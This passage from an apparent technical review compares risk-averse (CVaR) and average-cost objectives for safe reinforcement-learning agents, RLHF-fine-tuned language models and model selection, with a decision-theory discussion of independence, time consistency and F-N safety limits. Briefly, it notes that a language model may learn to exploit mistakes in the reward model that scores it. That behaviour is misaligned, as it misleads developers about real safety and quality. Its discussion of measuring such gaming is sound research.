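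The subgroups in these benchmarks are also far more common than most catastrophes. In datasets where the smallest group listed by Yang and colleagues has any training examples, that group usually makes up between 0.3% and 9% of the training data. If one request in 10,000 seeks help with a weapon, a validation set of 20,000 would contain about two such requests, too few to choose a model by. Even the best average in the tabular tests leaves errors on more than a quarter of the worst group, a rate that would be unacceptable if each error were a catastrophe.

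An evaluator who knows each group's share s_g, error rate e_g and cost per error c_g can calculate the expected cost directly as Σ s_g · e_g · c_g, and so doesn't need worst-group accuracy as a substitute.

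## What happens when agents and language models are trained on tail risk?

Training agents on tail risk has kept the cost of their worst episodes low in some simulated tasks, but a penalty on average cost worked just as well in the tasks where researchers compared the two directly. In harder tasks, neither approach worked. Small language models trained on their worst answers score better on those answers, often with little loss elsewhere. None of these experiments tested for events as rare as a catastrophe.

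### Cost budgets for agents

An agent acts over a series of steps called an episode, and its policy is the rule that chooses each action. Safe reinforcement learning gives the agent a reward to maximize and a separate cost to limit. With R for the total reward of an episode (the return) and C for its total cost, the usual problem is

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where d is the budget. Many methods turn the budget into a price λ on cost and maximize E[R] − λ · (E[C] − d). They raise λ when the average cost of recent episodes exceeds d and lower it when the average is below d.

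Costs within the budget therefore carry no penalty. With a budget of 25, a policy with a return of 101 and an average cost of 24 ranks above one with a return of 100 and no cost. Minimizing expected cost with a stated penalty per unit of cost would instead keep λ fixed.

*SteinGate* (2026) objects that a budget on average cost lets an agent offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is within a budget of 25, but its CVaR at α = 10% is 100.

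A CVaR constraint requires CVaR_α(C) ≤ d instead. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, enforce it by changing how the price adjusts:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (CVaR_α of recent episodes − d)),

where η sets the speed. CVaR is never lower than the average, so λ rises at least as fast as it would under a budget on the average.

As shown earlier, CVaR is at most the average divided by α. At α = 10%, an average cost of 25 therefore allows a CVaR of up to 250, and an average of 2.5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 25. Keswani and colleagues also account for errors in the agent's learned cost distribution. If its quantiles have a root-mean-square error of 5, an estimated CVaR of 25 guarantees a true CVaR of at most 25 + 5/√0.1, or about 41, while an estimated average of 25 guarantees only that the true CVaR is at most 300. However, their main comparison reports only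 average episode costs, so it does not show how well the constraint controlled the tail.

### Navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail directly in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot moves towards goals or buttons and incurs a cost for each step on which it touches a hazard or breaks another rule. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25. They trained agents with five standard methods that limit average cost, then ran each finished policy for 100 test episodes. The last column gives the average cost of the worst ten:

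| Task | Method | Return | Average cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
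| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But in eight of the nine rows the average cost also exceeds the budget, so these agents failed to meet the constraint they were trained to satisfy. On PointGoal1, the four methods other than CPO would exceed the budget even without their worst episodes, since the other 90% have an average cost of 36 to 43.

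CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) on PointGoal1 is the clear example of a safe average with an unsafe tail. The worst tenth of its episodes accounted for 73% of its total cost, and the rest had an average cost below 6. It also made little progress on the task, with a return of 2.9, while three other methods reached about 25. In a later test on PointPush1, two more methods had average costs of 8 and 20 but worst-tenth costs of 76 and 204. Their returns were also low, at about zero.

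Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter constraints in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1. They used four approaches:

- **Feasibility gating** (13 runs) predicts whether the agent can still avoid violations, and pursues reward only where it can.
- **Budget as state** (4 runs) shows the agent how much of its budget remains and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget runs out.
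- **Tail-driven pricing** (12 runs) adjusts λ using either the CVaR of the last ten episodes or their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- **A tail critic** (9 runs) predicts the distribution of future costs for each action and penalizes the average of its upper tail.

As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. Only 17 policies, all on PointGoal1, went through the same 100-episode test, and none met the tail limit. One of the 17 was an unconstrained reference. The evidence for the other runs comes from training logs. Each setting was run only once.

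Some of these failures may come from the training signal. At α = 10%, the CVaR of ten episodes is just the cost of the worst one, which is a very noisy basis for setting a price. The tail critic has a different problem, because it estimates the discounted cost still to come from the current state, while the test measures the total cost of whole episodes. (Even with perfect estimates, a plan that is best for CVaR at the start of an episode may not be best partway through.)

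An agent that earns no reward can still accumulate a high cost if it stops inside a hazard, because it incurs that cost on every step. This could explain why the SAC-Lagrangian agent on PointGoal2 had a return of zero and a worst-tenth cost of 455.

### Speed limits

Controlling the tail was much easier in four locomotion tasks, where a simulated body must move forward and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's own controller, OQ-SAC, penalizes the upper quarter of predicted costs with a fixed weight. It kept the worst-tenth cost within 25 in every training run on three of the tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth.

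They also tested a version of OQ-SAC that penalizes the average predicted cost, along with WCSAC, an older tail method that assumes costs follow a normal distribution:

| Method | HalfCheetah return | Worst tenth | Hopper return | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, average budget of 25 | 3,255 | 597 | 1,164 | 97 |
| OQ-SAC, tail penalty | 2,868 | 0 | 877 | 1.0 |
| OQ-SAC, average penalty | 2,948 | 0 | 1,246 | 0.5 |
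| WCSAC, tail penalty | 2,756 | 0 | 1,016 | 180 |

The average penalty controlled the tail as well as the tail penalty did, with a higher return on Hopper. The returns on HalfCheetah are not comparable because the tail version trained for half as long. Apart from its method of exploration, the average version is close to plain expected-cost training in which each violation subtracts 25 units of reward on HalfCheetah and 30 on Hopper.

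Lowering the average budget also worked in single runs. SAC-Lagrangian met the tail limit with a budget of 10 on HalfCheetah, where its return was 1,693, and a budget of 5 on Hopper, where its return was 1,000. WCSAC's result on Hopper shows that a tail penalty can fail on a task where an average penalty works.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high-return. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with median returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return, and on PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe.

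This explanation nearly restates the result, because a policy that is nearly always safe usually has a low worst-tenth cost. It also covers only the policies that training found, so a better method might still find safe and useful behavior in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming note that every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

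They tested the idea by changing the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one run per setting. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the worst-tenth cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16 hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and the cost reached 397. The run with two hazards didn't fit this pattern, as it was safe in 94% of episodes but had a return of about zero and a worst-tenth cost of 116.

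### A second comparison of agents

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compared seven methods on five tasks, training each method five times per task. It added an artificial cost that is small on most steps and jumps when the agent reaches unusual states. Of the 175 trained policies, 18 had an average cost within the budget but a tail cost above it. The tail was the worst 5% of test episodes, and each policy had only 20, so each tail cost came from a single episode.

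The CVaR-weighted method had much lower tail costs than PPO-Lagrangian, which limits the average cost. On one navigation task, its cost per step in the worst episode was 0.05, compared with 2.01 for PPO-Lagrangian, and its return was 17.1, compared with 18.8. On the Ant locomotion task, its worst-episode cost was 0.07, compared with 0.54, but its return was 77% lower. On both tasks, the average cost was reduced by an even larger factor than the tail cost. In navigation, for example, it was 0.02, compared with 1.46. The CVaR-weighted agents were therefore more cautious in general, and a heavier penalty on average cost might have had a similar effect.

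### Fine-tuning language models on their worst answers

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Training maximizes the average score minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model.

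*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) replaced the average with CVaR. At each step, the model completes a batch of prompts. Updates use the whole batch at first, then gradually narrow to the lowest-scoring 20% to 40% of completions, which lets the model learn from successful completions early on.

They trained GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters, to complete film reviews positively and other texts without toxicity. Automatic classifiers scored the results. On the most negative film-review prompts, the average sentiment score rose from −1.16 with ordinary RLHF to −0.44. Scores on the most toxic prompts in two other datasets also improved, from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews, with perplexity rising from 44.3 to 47.4. In a single run with a 6-billion-parameter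 model, the sentiment gain was smaller, from −1.51 to −1.11.

The tail in these tests is the worst prompts, not the model's worst answers, so it would not include a toxic reply to a harmless prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues also report better average scores over all prompts, which is surprising because RLHF already maximizes the average score minus the KL penalty. Either RLHF had not finished improving, or the CVaR version moved further from its starting model. Its higher perplexity fits the second explanation.

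Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give the model α as an input, so that an operator can choose the degree of risk aversion without retraining. They define the tail separately for each prompt:

maximize the average over prompts x of CVaR_α(score of the answers to x),

where CVaR here means the average of the lowest scores. A small network predicts the threshold for each prompt and each α. This objective is averse to bad luck in the choice of words but not to rare prompts, so a rare prompt that always leads to a harmful answer gets no more weight than it would under ordinary RLHF.

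Most of their results come from a model with 70 million parameters. The table compares the adjustable model with models trained at a single α using Chaudhary and colleagues' method. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| α = 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
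| α = 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training at α = 10% instead of 90% greatly improved the worst 20% of answers. On film reviews, it lowered the score over the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. On safety, it raised the score over the worst 80%, which is odd because 90% is much closer to 80% than 10% is. Training at 90% probably stopped before reaching its best result. The table does not include the average over all answers.

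The models that scored these answers also supplied the training reward, so the language model may have learned to exploit their mistakes. To check for this, Liu and colleagues had a separate language model judge the answers. It preferred models trained for a single α to the adjustable model in 49% to 56% of comparisons. They acknowledge that no people evaluated the answers.

Errors in human feedback, like errors in labels, can do much more damage under CVaR than under an average. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about feedback errors concentrated on the worst episodes.

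### Constraining the whole distribution of harm

Safe RLHF, an established method, uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It maximizes average helpfulness while limiting the average harm score, which plays the role of a cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace this limit with a constraint based on stochastic dominance. They call the method RAD. Ideally, the new model's cost would be lower than the starting model's at every quantile. The constraint they use is

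∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_start(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ,

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q over all prompts and answers, w(q) sets how much each quantile counts, and κ is the required improvement. Equal weights treat all quantiles alike, while CVaR weights count only the tail.

The constraint counts only the quantiles that improve, so a model can satisfy it even if its tail gets much worse. Suppose a new model lowers the cost of the best 90% of answers by 20 and raises the cost of the worst 10% by 100. With equal weights, the left side is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which satisfies the constraint at κ = 10, the value used in the experiments. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if no quantile gets worse, and they expect training to approach that condition.

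They tested the method on a model with 3 billion parameters. The harm model used in training also scored these results, and the last column uses the paper's own cost scale:

| Training | Safe answers | Reduction in average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 0 |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | 138.5 |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 147.1 |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 126.8 |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 147.9 |

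With CVaR weights, 3% of answers were unsafe, compared with 7% under Safe RLHF, and the CVaR of the cost was also lower. But the average cost was higher, and the answers had a lower win rate when scored by the helpfulness model. Exponential weights, which give every quantile some weight but give the worst ones more, reduced unsafe answers almost as much without reducing helpfulness or raising the average cost.

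The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. A separate language model judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. This gap is smaller than the variation between training runs. The exponential version did better, at 28.0% and 19.9%.

### Searching for bad outputs during training

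All these methods learn only from answers that the model happens to produce. If the chance of a particular failure is one in a million, a batch of 256 answers contains it about once in 3,900 steps. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second language model to look for such failures. It aims to produce each output s with a probability proportional to

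p(s) · exp(−b · r(s)),

where p(s) is the main model's probability of s, r(s) is its reward and b sets how strongly the search favors low rewards. This is exponential tilting applied to outputs. The main model takes an ordinary reinforcement-learning step on its own answers, plus a second step that lowers the probability of the outputs from the search.

In a toy test, a small model completed one prompt with two tokens (words or parts of words), so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first, then hardly at all. The new method continued to reduce it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

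They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. They counted an output as bad if its reward-model score fell below a threshold they chose by reading examples. Ordinary training and its variants could also reduce bad outputs, but they gave up more average return than the new method did. For the smaller model, the new method had an advantage only when bad outputs were already rare.

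The search roughly doubles the computation per step, so the new method took half as many training steps in these comparisons. When Zhao and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, which lengthens training, the new method fell far behind ordinary methods that took twice as many steps. They also warn that the second model learns to produce harmful text, so a capable version would be dangerous if stolen.

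### Image generators

Researchers have also applied CVaR to diffusion and flow models, which generate images and other data by gradually turning noise into a finished sample. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes a model to avoid its worst samples or, when the goal is novel designs, to improve its best ones.

*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) steers a diffusion model while it generates samples, leaving the model itself unchanged. Liang and Yu minimize a mixture of average cost and CVaR, plus a KL penalty, and report better tail results at a competitive average cost. But they tested the method on artificial data and on images scored for file size and appearance, so the results provide no evidence about harm.

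### How rare were the failures in these tests?

If the samples are independent, the rule of three gives the highest failure rate that a clean test of each size would leave possible at 95% confidence:

| Experiment | Test samples per model | Failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 episodes | 14% |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 100 episodes | 3% |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 5,000 prompts | 0.06% |
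| Zhao and colleagues, larger model | 10,000 answers | 0.03% |
| Zhao and colleagues, smaller model | 50,000 answers | 0.006% |

Zhao and colleagues cite one-in-a-million failures as a reason for their work, but a test of 50,000 answers has only a 5% chance of containing one. Their search model could help measure rarer failures by importance sampling, but they used it only for training and measured the results by plain sampling. The failures in all these experiments were also mild, such as speeding in a simulation or rude text from a small model.

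## If the costs of errors are right, is there still a reason for risk aversion?

If the stated costs measure how bad each outcome is, decision theory gives a strong argument for minimizing their plain average. The argument rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four axioms. Three require, roughly, that a person can compare any two lotteries, that the comparisons are transitive, and that no outcome is infinitely good or bad. The fourth, independence, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two is better. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function, and a cost is utility with the sign reversed.

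Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem in 1954 for people who have to form their own probabilities. In place of independence, he assumed the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same results whenever an event doesn't occur, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it does.

These theorems suggest a way to set costs. The operator of a request filter can ask what chance of a dangerous miss would be as bad as one certain needless refusal. If the answer is 1 in 5,000, a miss costs 5,000 refusals. An operator who dreads disasters more might answer 1 in 20,000, making the cost 20,000. Either way, the number already includes the operator's attitude to risk, so a tail objective that gives the miss extra weight counts its severity twice. This is why minimizing CVaR selected model B over model A earlier, even though preventing each catastrophe cost more than the catastrophe's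 stated cost.

### How CVaR breaks the independence axiom

Take α = 50% and compare a certain loss of 1 with a 40% chance of losing 2. The worst half of the second lottery consists of the 40% chance of losing 2 and a 10% chance of losing nothing, so its CVaR is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The table shows what happens when something else replaces each lottery half of the time:

| | CVaR, certain loss of 1 | CVaR, 40% chance of 2 | Mean, certain loss of 1 | Mean, 40% chance of 2 |
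|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Half the time, a loss of 10 instead | 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Half the time, no loss instead | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Before any mixing, the certain loss has a lower CVaR than the other lottery. Mixing the loss of 10 into both lotteries makes their CVaRs equal, because that loss then fills the whole tail. Mixing in "no loss" instead gives the certain loss the higher CVaR. The means rank the two lotteries the same way in every row.

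The situation in the last row can arise in practice. Suppose two models have these loss distributions on a test set, and a developer doubles the test set by adding easy cases on which both models have zero loss. The CVaR at 50% now favors the other model, although the new cases provide no information about which model is better.

Whether this makes CVaR irrational depends partly on what the costs mean. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, distinguishes two meanings of "utility". In the first, utility is whatever number represents a person's choices between lotteries, so it already includes their aversion to risk and the double-counting objection is correct. In the second, utility measures how good an outcome is, apart from any risk. A person could then value every life equally and still prefer a safer option. A critic who calls that preference irrational has to defend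 independence itself as a requirement of rationality.

Thoma argues that designers of AI agents usually adopt the second reading without noticing that it doesn't settle how the agent should treat risk. They specify how well each outcome meets the goals, then train the agent to maximize the average.

### Plans that change partway

An agent that makes several decisions can also find that its CVaR-optimal plan no longer seems optimal partway through. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with α = 10%, which I have converted from rewards to losses. The task ends without loss 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the agent reaches state B and chooses between a safe action, with a loss of 2, and a risky action, with a 90% chance of losing 1 and a 10% chance of losing 4.

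| Action in state B | CVaR at 10%, before the start | CVaR at 10%, on reaching B | Expected cost, on reaching B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Risky | 1.3 | 4 | 1.3 |

Before the start, the worst 10% of cases are exactly the visits to B, so the CVaR averages over everything that can happen there. Once the agent reaches B, the worst 10% of what can still happen is the loss of 4. The agent therefore plans to take the risky action at B but takes the safe one when it gets there. An agent that minimizes expected cost chooses the risky action both when planning and at B.

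One repair is to commit to the original plan, which amounts to changing α along the way. In the example, α rises from 10% to 100% when the agent reaches B. The agent's choice in B then depends on how likely it was to avoid B, even though that probability no longer affects anything that can happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a more general result, proved by Peter Hammond in 1988, that over time, people who do not maximize expected utility either act inconsistently or let something other than consequences guide their choices.

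Another fix is nested CVaR, which works backwards, taking the CVaR of the next stage's CVaRs. An agent using it plans the safe action and sticks to it, but its caution compounds from stage to stage. Suppose a loss of 5 happens only if three independent 10% events occur in a row, a probability of 1 in 1,000. The ordinary CVaR at 10% is 0.05, but the nested CVaR is 5, so the agent would accept a certain loss of 4 to avoid the risk. Gagne and Dayan's nested agent behaves similarly in their extended version of the problem.

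Even nesting does not remove every inconsistency. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) gives a case with a tail fraction below 50% in which a plan has the lowest possible overall value, 4, but has a value of 2 in a branch where 1 was achievable. The higher value in that branch doesn't affect the overall value because the branch is never part of the worst case.

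These problems matter for agents that replan during a task and for training methods that re-estimate the tail from each state. They matter less for a classifier that makes one decision per case or a policy fixed before deployment, since neither replans.

### Would a convex cost be enough?

Cost tables often list dollars or deaths, but ten times as many deaths may be more than ten times as bad. If so, the listed costs mismeasure harm, and a convex cost function, whose slope increases with the loss, can correct them. For example, squaring the number of deaths makes one accident with 100 deaths as costly as 10,000 accidents with one death each. The average of a convex cost still satisfies independence and produces consistent plans, and ordinary ERM can minimize it.

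For any given set of models, there is even a convex cost that selects the same model as CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula averages t + max(0, L − t)/α, which is a convex function of the loss L when t is fixed. If t is fixed at the VaR of the model with the lowest CVaR, no other model can have a lower average, because its CVaR would then be lower too. Löhr and colleagues use the same fact to split CVaR minimization into a separate problem for each input.

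An operator chooses a cost function in advance, whereas t* changes with the models and the data. In the first row of the independence table, t* is 1, so a loss of 1 adds nothing beyond the threshold. In the last row, t* is 0, and every unit of loss counts double. CVaR breaks the axiom because t* changes in this way. The function also describes harm oddly, because it treats all losses up to t* as equally bad. An operator who thinks large accidents are disproportionately bad would do better to choose a cost function that reflects this view.

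A convex cost can have an infinite average, as the squared cost does when the tail index k is 2 or less. Convex costs also cannot explain much caution about small stakes without implying absurd caution about large ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about someone who would always reject an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, no matter how rich they were. If that person maximizes expected utility, they must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount at all.

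### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

Thoma describes a rescue center that can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first it will certainly save one person, and at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number saved is 1 at the first accident and 1.5 at the second. Thoma expects that many people would choose the certain rescue and doubts that this is irrational or immoral. If the chance of saving three were 34%, the gamble would still have the higher average, at 1.02, but it is hard to see what would be wrong with declining it. A curved utility function could produce this choice only by valuing the third life less than the first.

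The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such choices with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. It orders the outcomes from the worst utility u₁ to the best and adds up the improvements:

u₁ + Σ r(pᵢ) · (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summed from the second-worst outcome up,

where pᵢ is the probability of getting uᵢ or better and r sets how much that probability counts. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of saving three people is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the certain rescue is better.

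The best-known evidence for the theory is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to the second lottery in the table below, but prefer the fourth lottery to the third. Both choices turn on the same trade, an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so no utility function can produce both preferences under expected utility. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, Buchak's formula produces both:

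| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing | 1.09 | 0.990 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.020 |

CVaR corresponds to an extreme choice of r, which stays at zero until p reaches 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1. The 50% chance of saving three people therefore has no value if α is 50% or less. Buchak's theory supports a mixture of mean and CVaR better than it supports plain CVaR, because the mixture's r rises everywhere and so gives every improvement some weight.

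Critics object mainly to how such an agent behaves over time. Briggs's review (2015) of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* discusses agents who pay to avoid learning something. In the two-stage example, learning that it has reached B makes the agent switch to the safe action. An agent that foresaw this would accept an added loss of up to 0.7 to choose before finding out, because choosing early would lower its CVaR from 2 to 1.3. Buchak answers that an agent who sticks to a plan can't be exploited in this way. For an agent who cannot commit, learning the facts and still taking the risky action looks better but was never an option. Briggs finds drawbacks on both sides and suggests that the two theories might suit different levels of idealization.

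*Rational risk-aversion* (2024) raises a different objection. A person who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to tossing a coin between them, and Buchak's theory violates this principle. CVaR violates it too. At α = 50%, a guaranteed loss of 1.6 and a 40% chance of losing 2 both have a CVaR of 1.6, but a coin toss between them has a CVaR of 1.76. The paper also criticizes expected utility for forbidding reasonable preferences.

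Even if Buchak is right, nobody has to be risk-averse to be rational. As Ahmed's review, *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, points out, Buchak accepts that maximizing expected utility is sufficient for rational preferences and denies only that it is necessary.

### Many copies of one model

A developer's decision applies to every copy of a model, which strengthens the argument for going by averages. Thoma imagines the rescue choice repeated 100 times with independent outcomes. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that a user who faces the choice once may reasonably want a cautious machine, but a designer or regulator who controls many such choices should be risk-neutral in each one.

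This reasoning assumes that the outcomes are independent. If one hidden flaw determines all 100 gambles, there is a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The designer then faces the original gamble on a larger scale, and repetition is no reassurance. Physical safety systems can also fail together. The 1953 flood caused about 140 breaches across roughly ten of today's separately protected areas, according to Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*.

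Joint failure is a good reason to care about the tail of the total harm, but, as shown earlier, CVaR per query does not reflect it, whereas a convex cost on the total does. In the earlier example of a million queries, the average squared number of catastrophes is 2 if failures are independent and one million if they all happen together. An operator who considers simultaneous failures especially bad can therefore express this as a cost on the whole deployment. The main difficulty is estimating how strongly failures depend on each other.

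### When the probabilities are uncertain

A developer who trusts the costs but not the probabilities does not need a new objective for that reason alone. If the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 or 3 in 10,000, expected cost uses the average, 2 in 10,000. Such a correction can change the decision, because model B has a lower expected cost than model A if catastrophes are more than 1.5 times as likely as estimated for both models.

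Some theorists think uncertainty about probabilities deserves extra caution. The standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg, is an urn in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown mix. People commonly prefer a bet on red to one on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single probability for black is consistent with both preferences. Maximin expected utility allows both because it ranks each bet by its lowest expected value over all possible mixes. For a prize worth 1, the lowest values are 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 2/3 for black or yellow, and 1/3 for red or yellow.

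CVaR is a rule of this kind. At α = 1%, it guards against any group of cases becoming up to 100 times as common, including harmless but difficult requests. A developer who expects weapon requests to triple at most could instead calculate the expected cost with three times as many of them, which would guard against only that shift.

The decision rule that Löhr and colleagues propose has a separate setting for each of the two kinds of caution. One is the tail fraction, and the other determines how implausible a set of label probabilities must be before the rule ignores it. With the tail fraction at 100%, the rule is cautious about probabilities but neutral about losses.

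CVaR training also tends to even out predicted probabilities. In an example from the same paper, the true probabilities of two classes are 80% and 20%, and the threshold on the cross-entropy loss is 0.5. The best predictions for the tail objective are then 61% and 39%. If an operator later applies the stated costs to these predictions, the rarer class gets extra weight in both training and the decision.

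The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers see no practical reason to be averse to uncertain probabilities, and that rules such as maximin expected utility also have problems with sequences of choices.

### A price or a cap?

The cost of an extreme event is often a guess. CVaR depends on that guess because it averages the stated costs in the tail. If the operator raises the cost of a catastrophe tenfold, its contribution to the CVaR also rises tenfold. A cap on how often catastrophes may happen doesn't require a cost estimate, so it may seem safer, but whoever chooses the cap still implies a cost through what they are willing to sacrifice to meet it. A rough estimate is sometimes enough. To choose between models A and B, an operator only has to judge whether a catastrophe is worse than 15,000 small errors.

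Regulators of dangerous installations have used caps for decades. An F-N curve shows, for each number n, how often per year accidents kill n or more people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, describes limit lines of the form

F(n) ≤ C/nˢ,

where C is the permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death and s is the slope. Engineers call a line with s = 1 risk-neutral and one with s = 2 risk-averse. The Dutch criterion for each industrial site has C = 1 in 1,000 and s = 2:

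| Deaths | Dutch limit per year | Limit with a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

Authorities first developed the criterion for stations selling liquefied petroleum gas and later extended it to other major hazards. They treat it as a reference value and may exceed it if they give reasons. Jonkman and colleagues explain the extra strictness by how people react to disasters, since a single large accident can shock a nation while many small ones can pass almost unnoticed. But this explanation concerns how bad large accidents are, so a convex cost could express it. For a site with only one possible accident size, the Dutch limit is exactly a cap of 1 in 1,000 on the expected square of the number of deaths.

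Only some Dutch policies are averse to large accidents. *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on these policies, points out that cost-benefit analyses for the country's flood defenses value deaths linearly. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defenses proposed a more cautious national rule, limiting the expected number of deaths plus three standard deviations. A 1-in-100 chance of one death and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100 deaths have the same average, but score about 0.31 and 3.01 under this rule. The rule has the same form as the "mean plus one standard deviation" objective and can also penalize an improvement.

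The slope may matter less than the dispute suggests. Jonkman and colleagues ranked flood-prone areas by how high a limit line would have to be to accommodate them. The same eight areas ranked worst whether the slope was 1 or 2, though in a somewhat different order.

A cap also needs reliable probabilities, which are hard to get for rare accidents. Jonkman and colleagues report that estimates of industrial risk varied by orders of magnitude depending on the analyst's judgment and the model. The Dutch government responded by prescribing a single model, which makes results comparable but not necessarily accurate. Applying the same limit everywhere also ignores that reducing the risk costs much more at some sites than at others.

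### The objections of Evans and Verlander

The best-known critique of these limits is Evans and Verlander (1997), *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* They argue that F-N lines lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgments, and that regulators should instead minimize expected disutility, or average harm.

The judgments can be unreasonable because whether a site passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the limit line. Suppose the line is F(n) = 1/n. A site that has one accident with ten deaths every ten years is just tolerable, and so is a site whose curve follows the line all the way up to 1,000 deaths, even though the average number of deaths per year is one at the first site and about 7.5 at the second.

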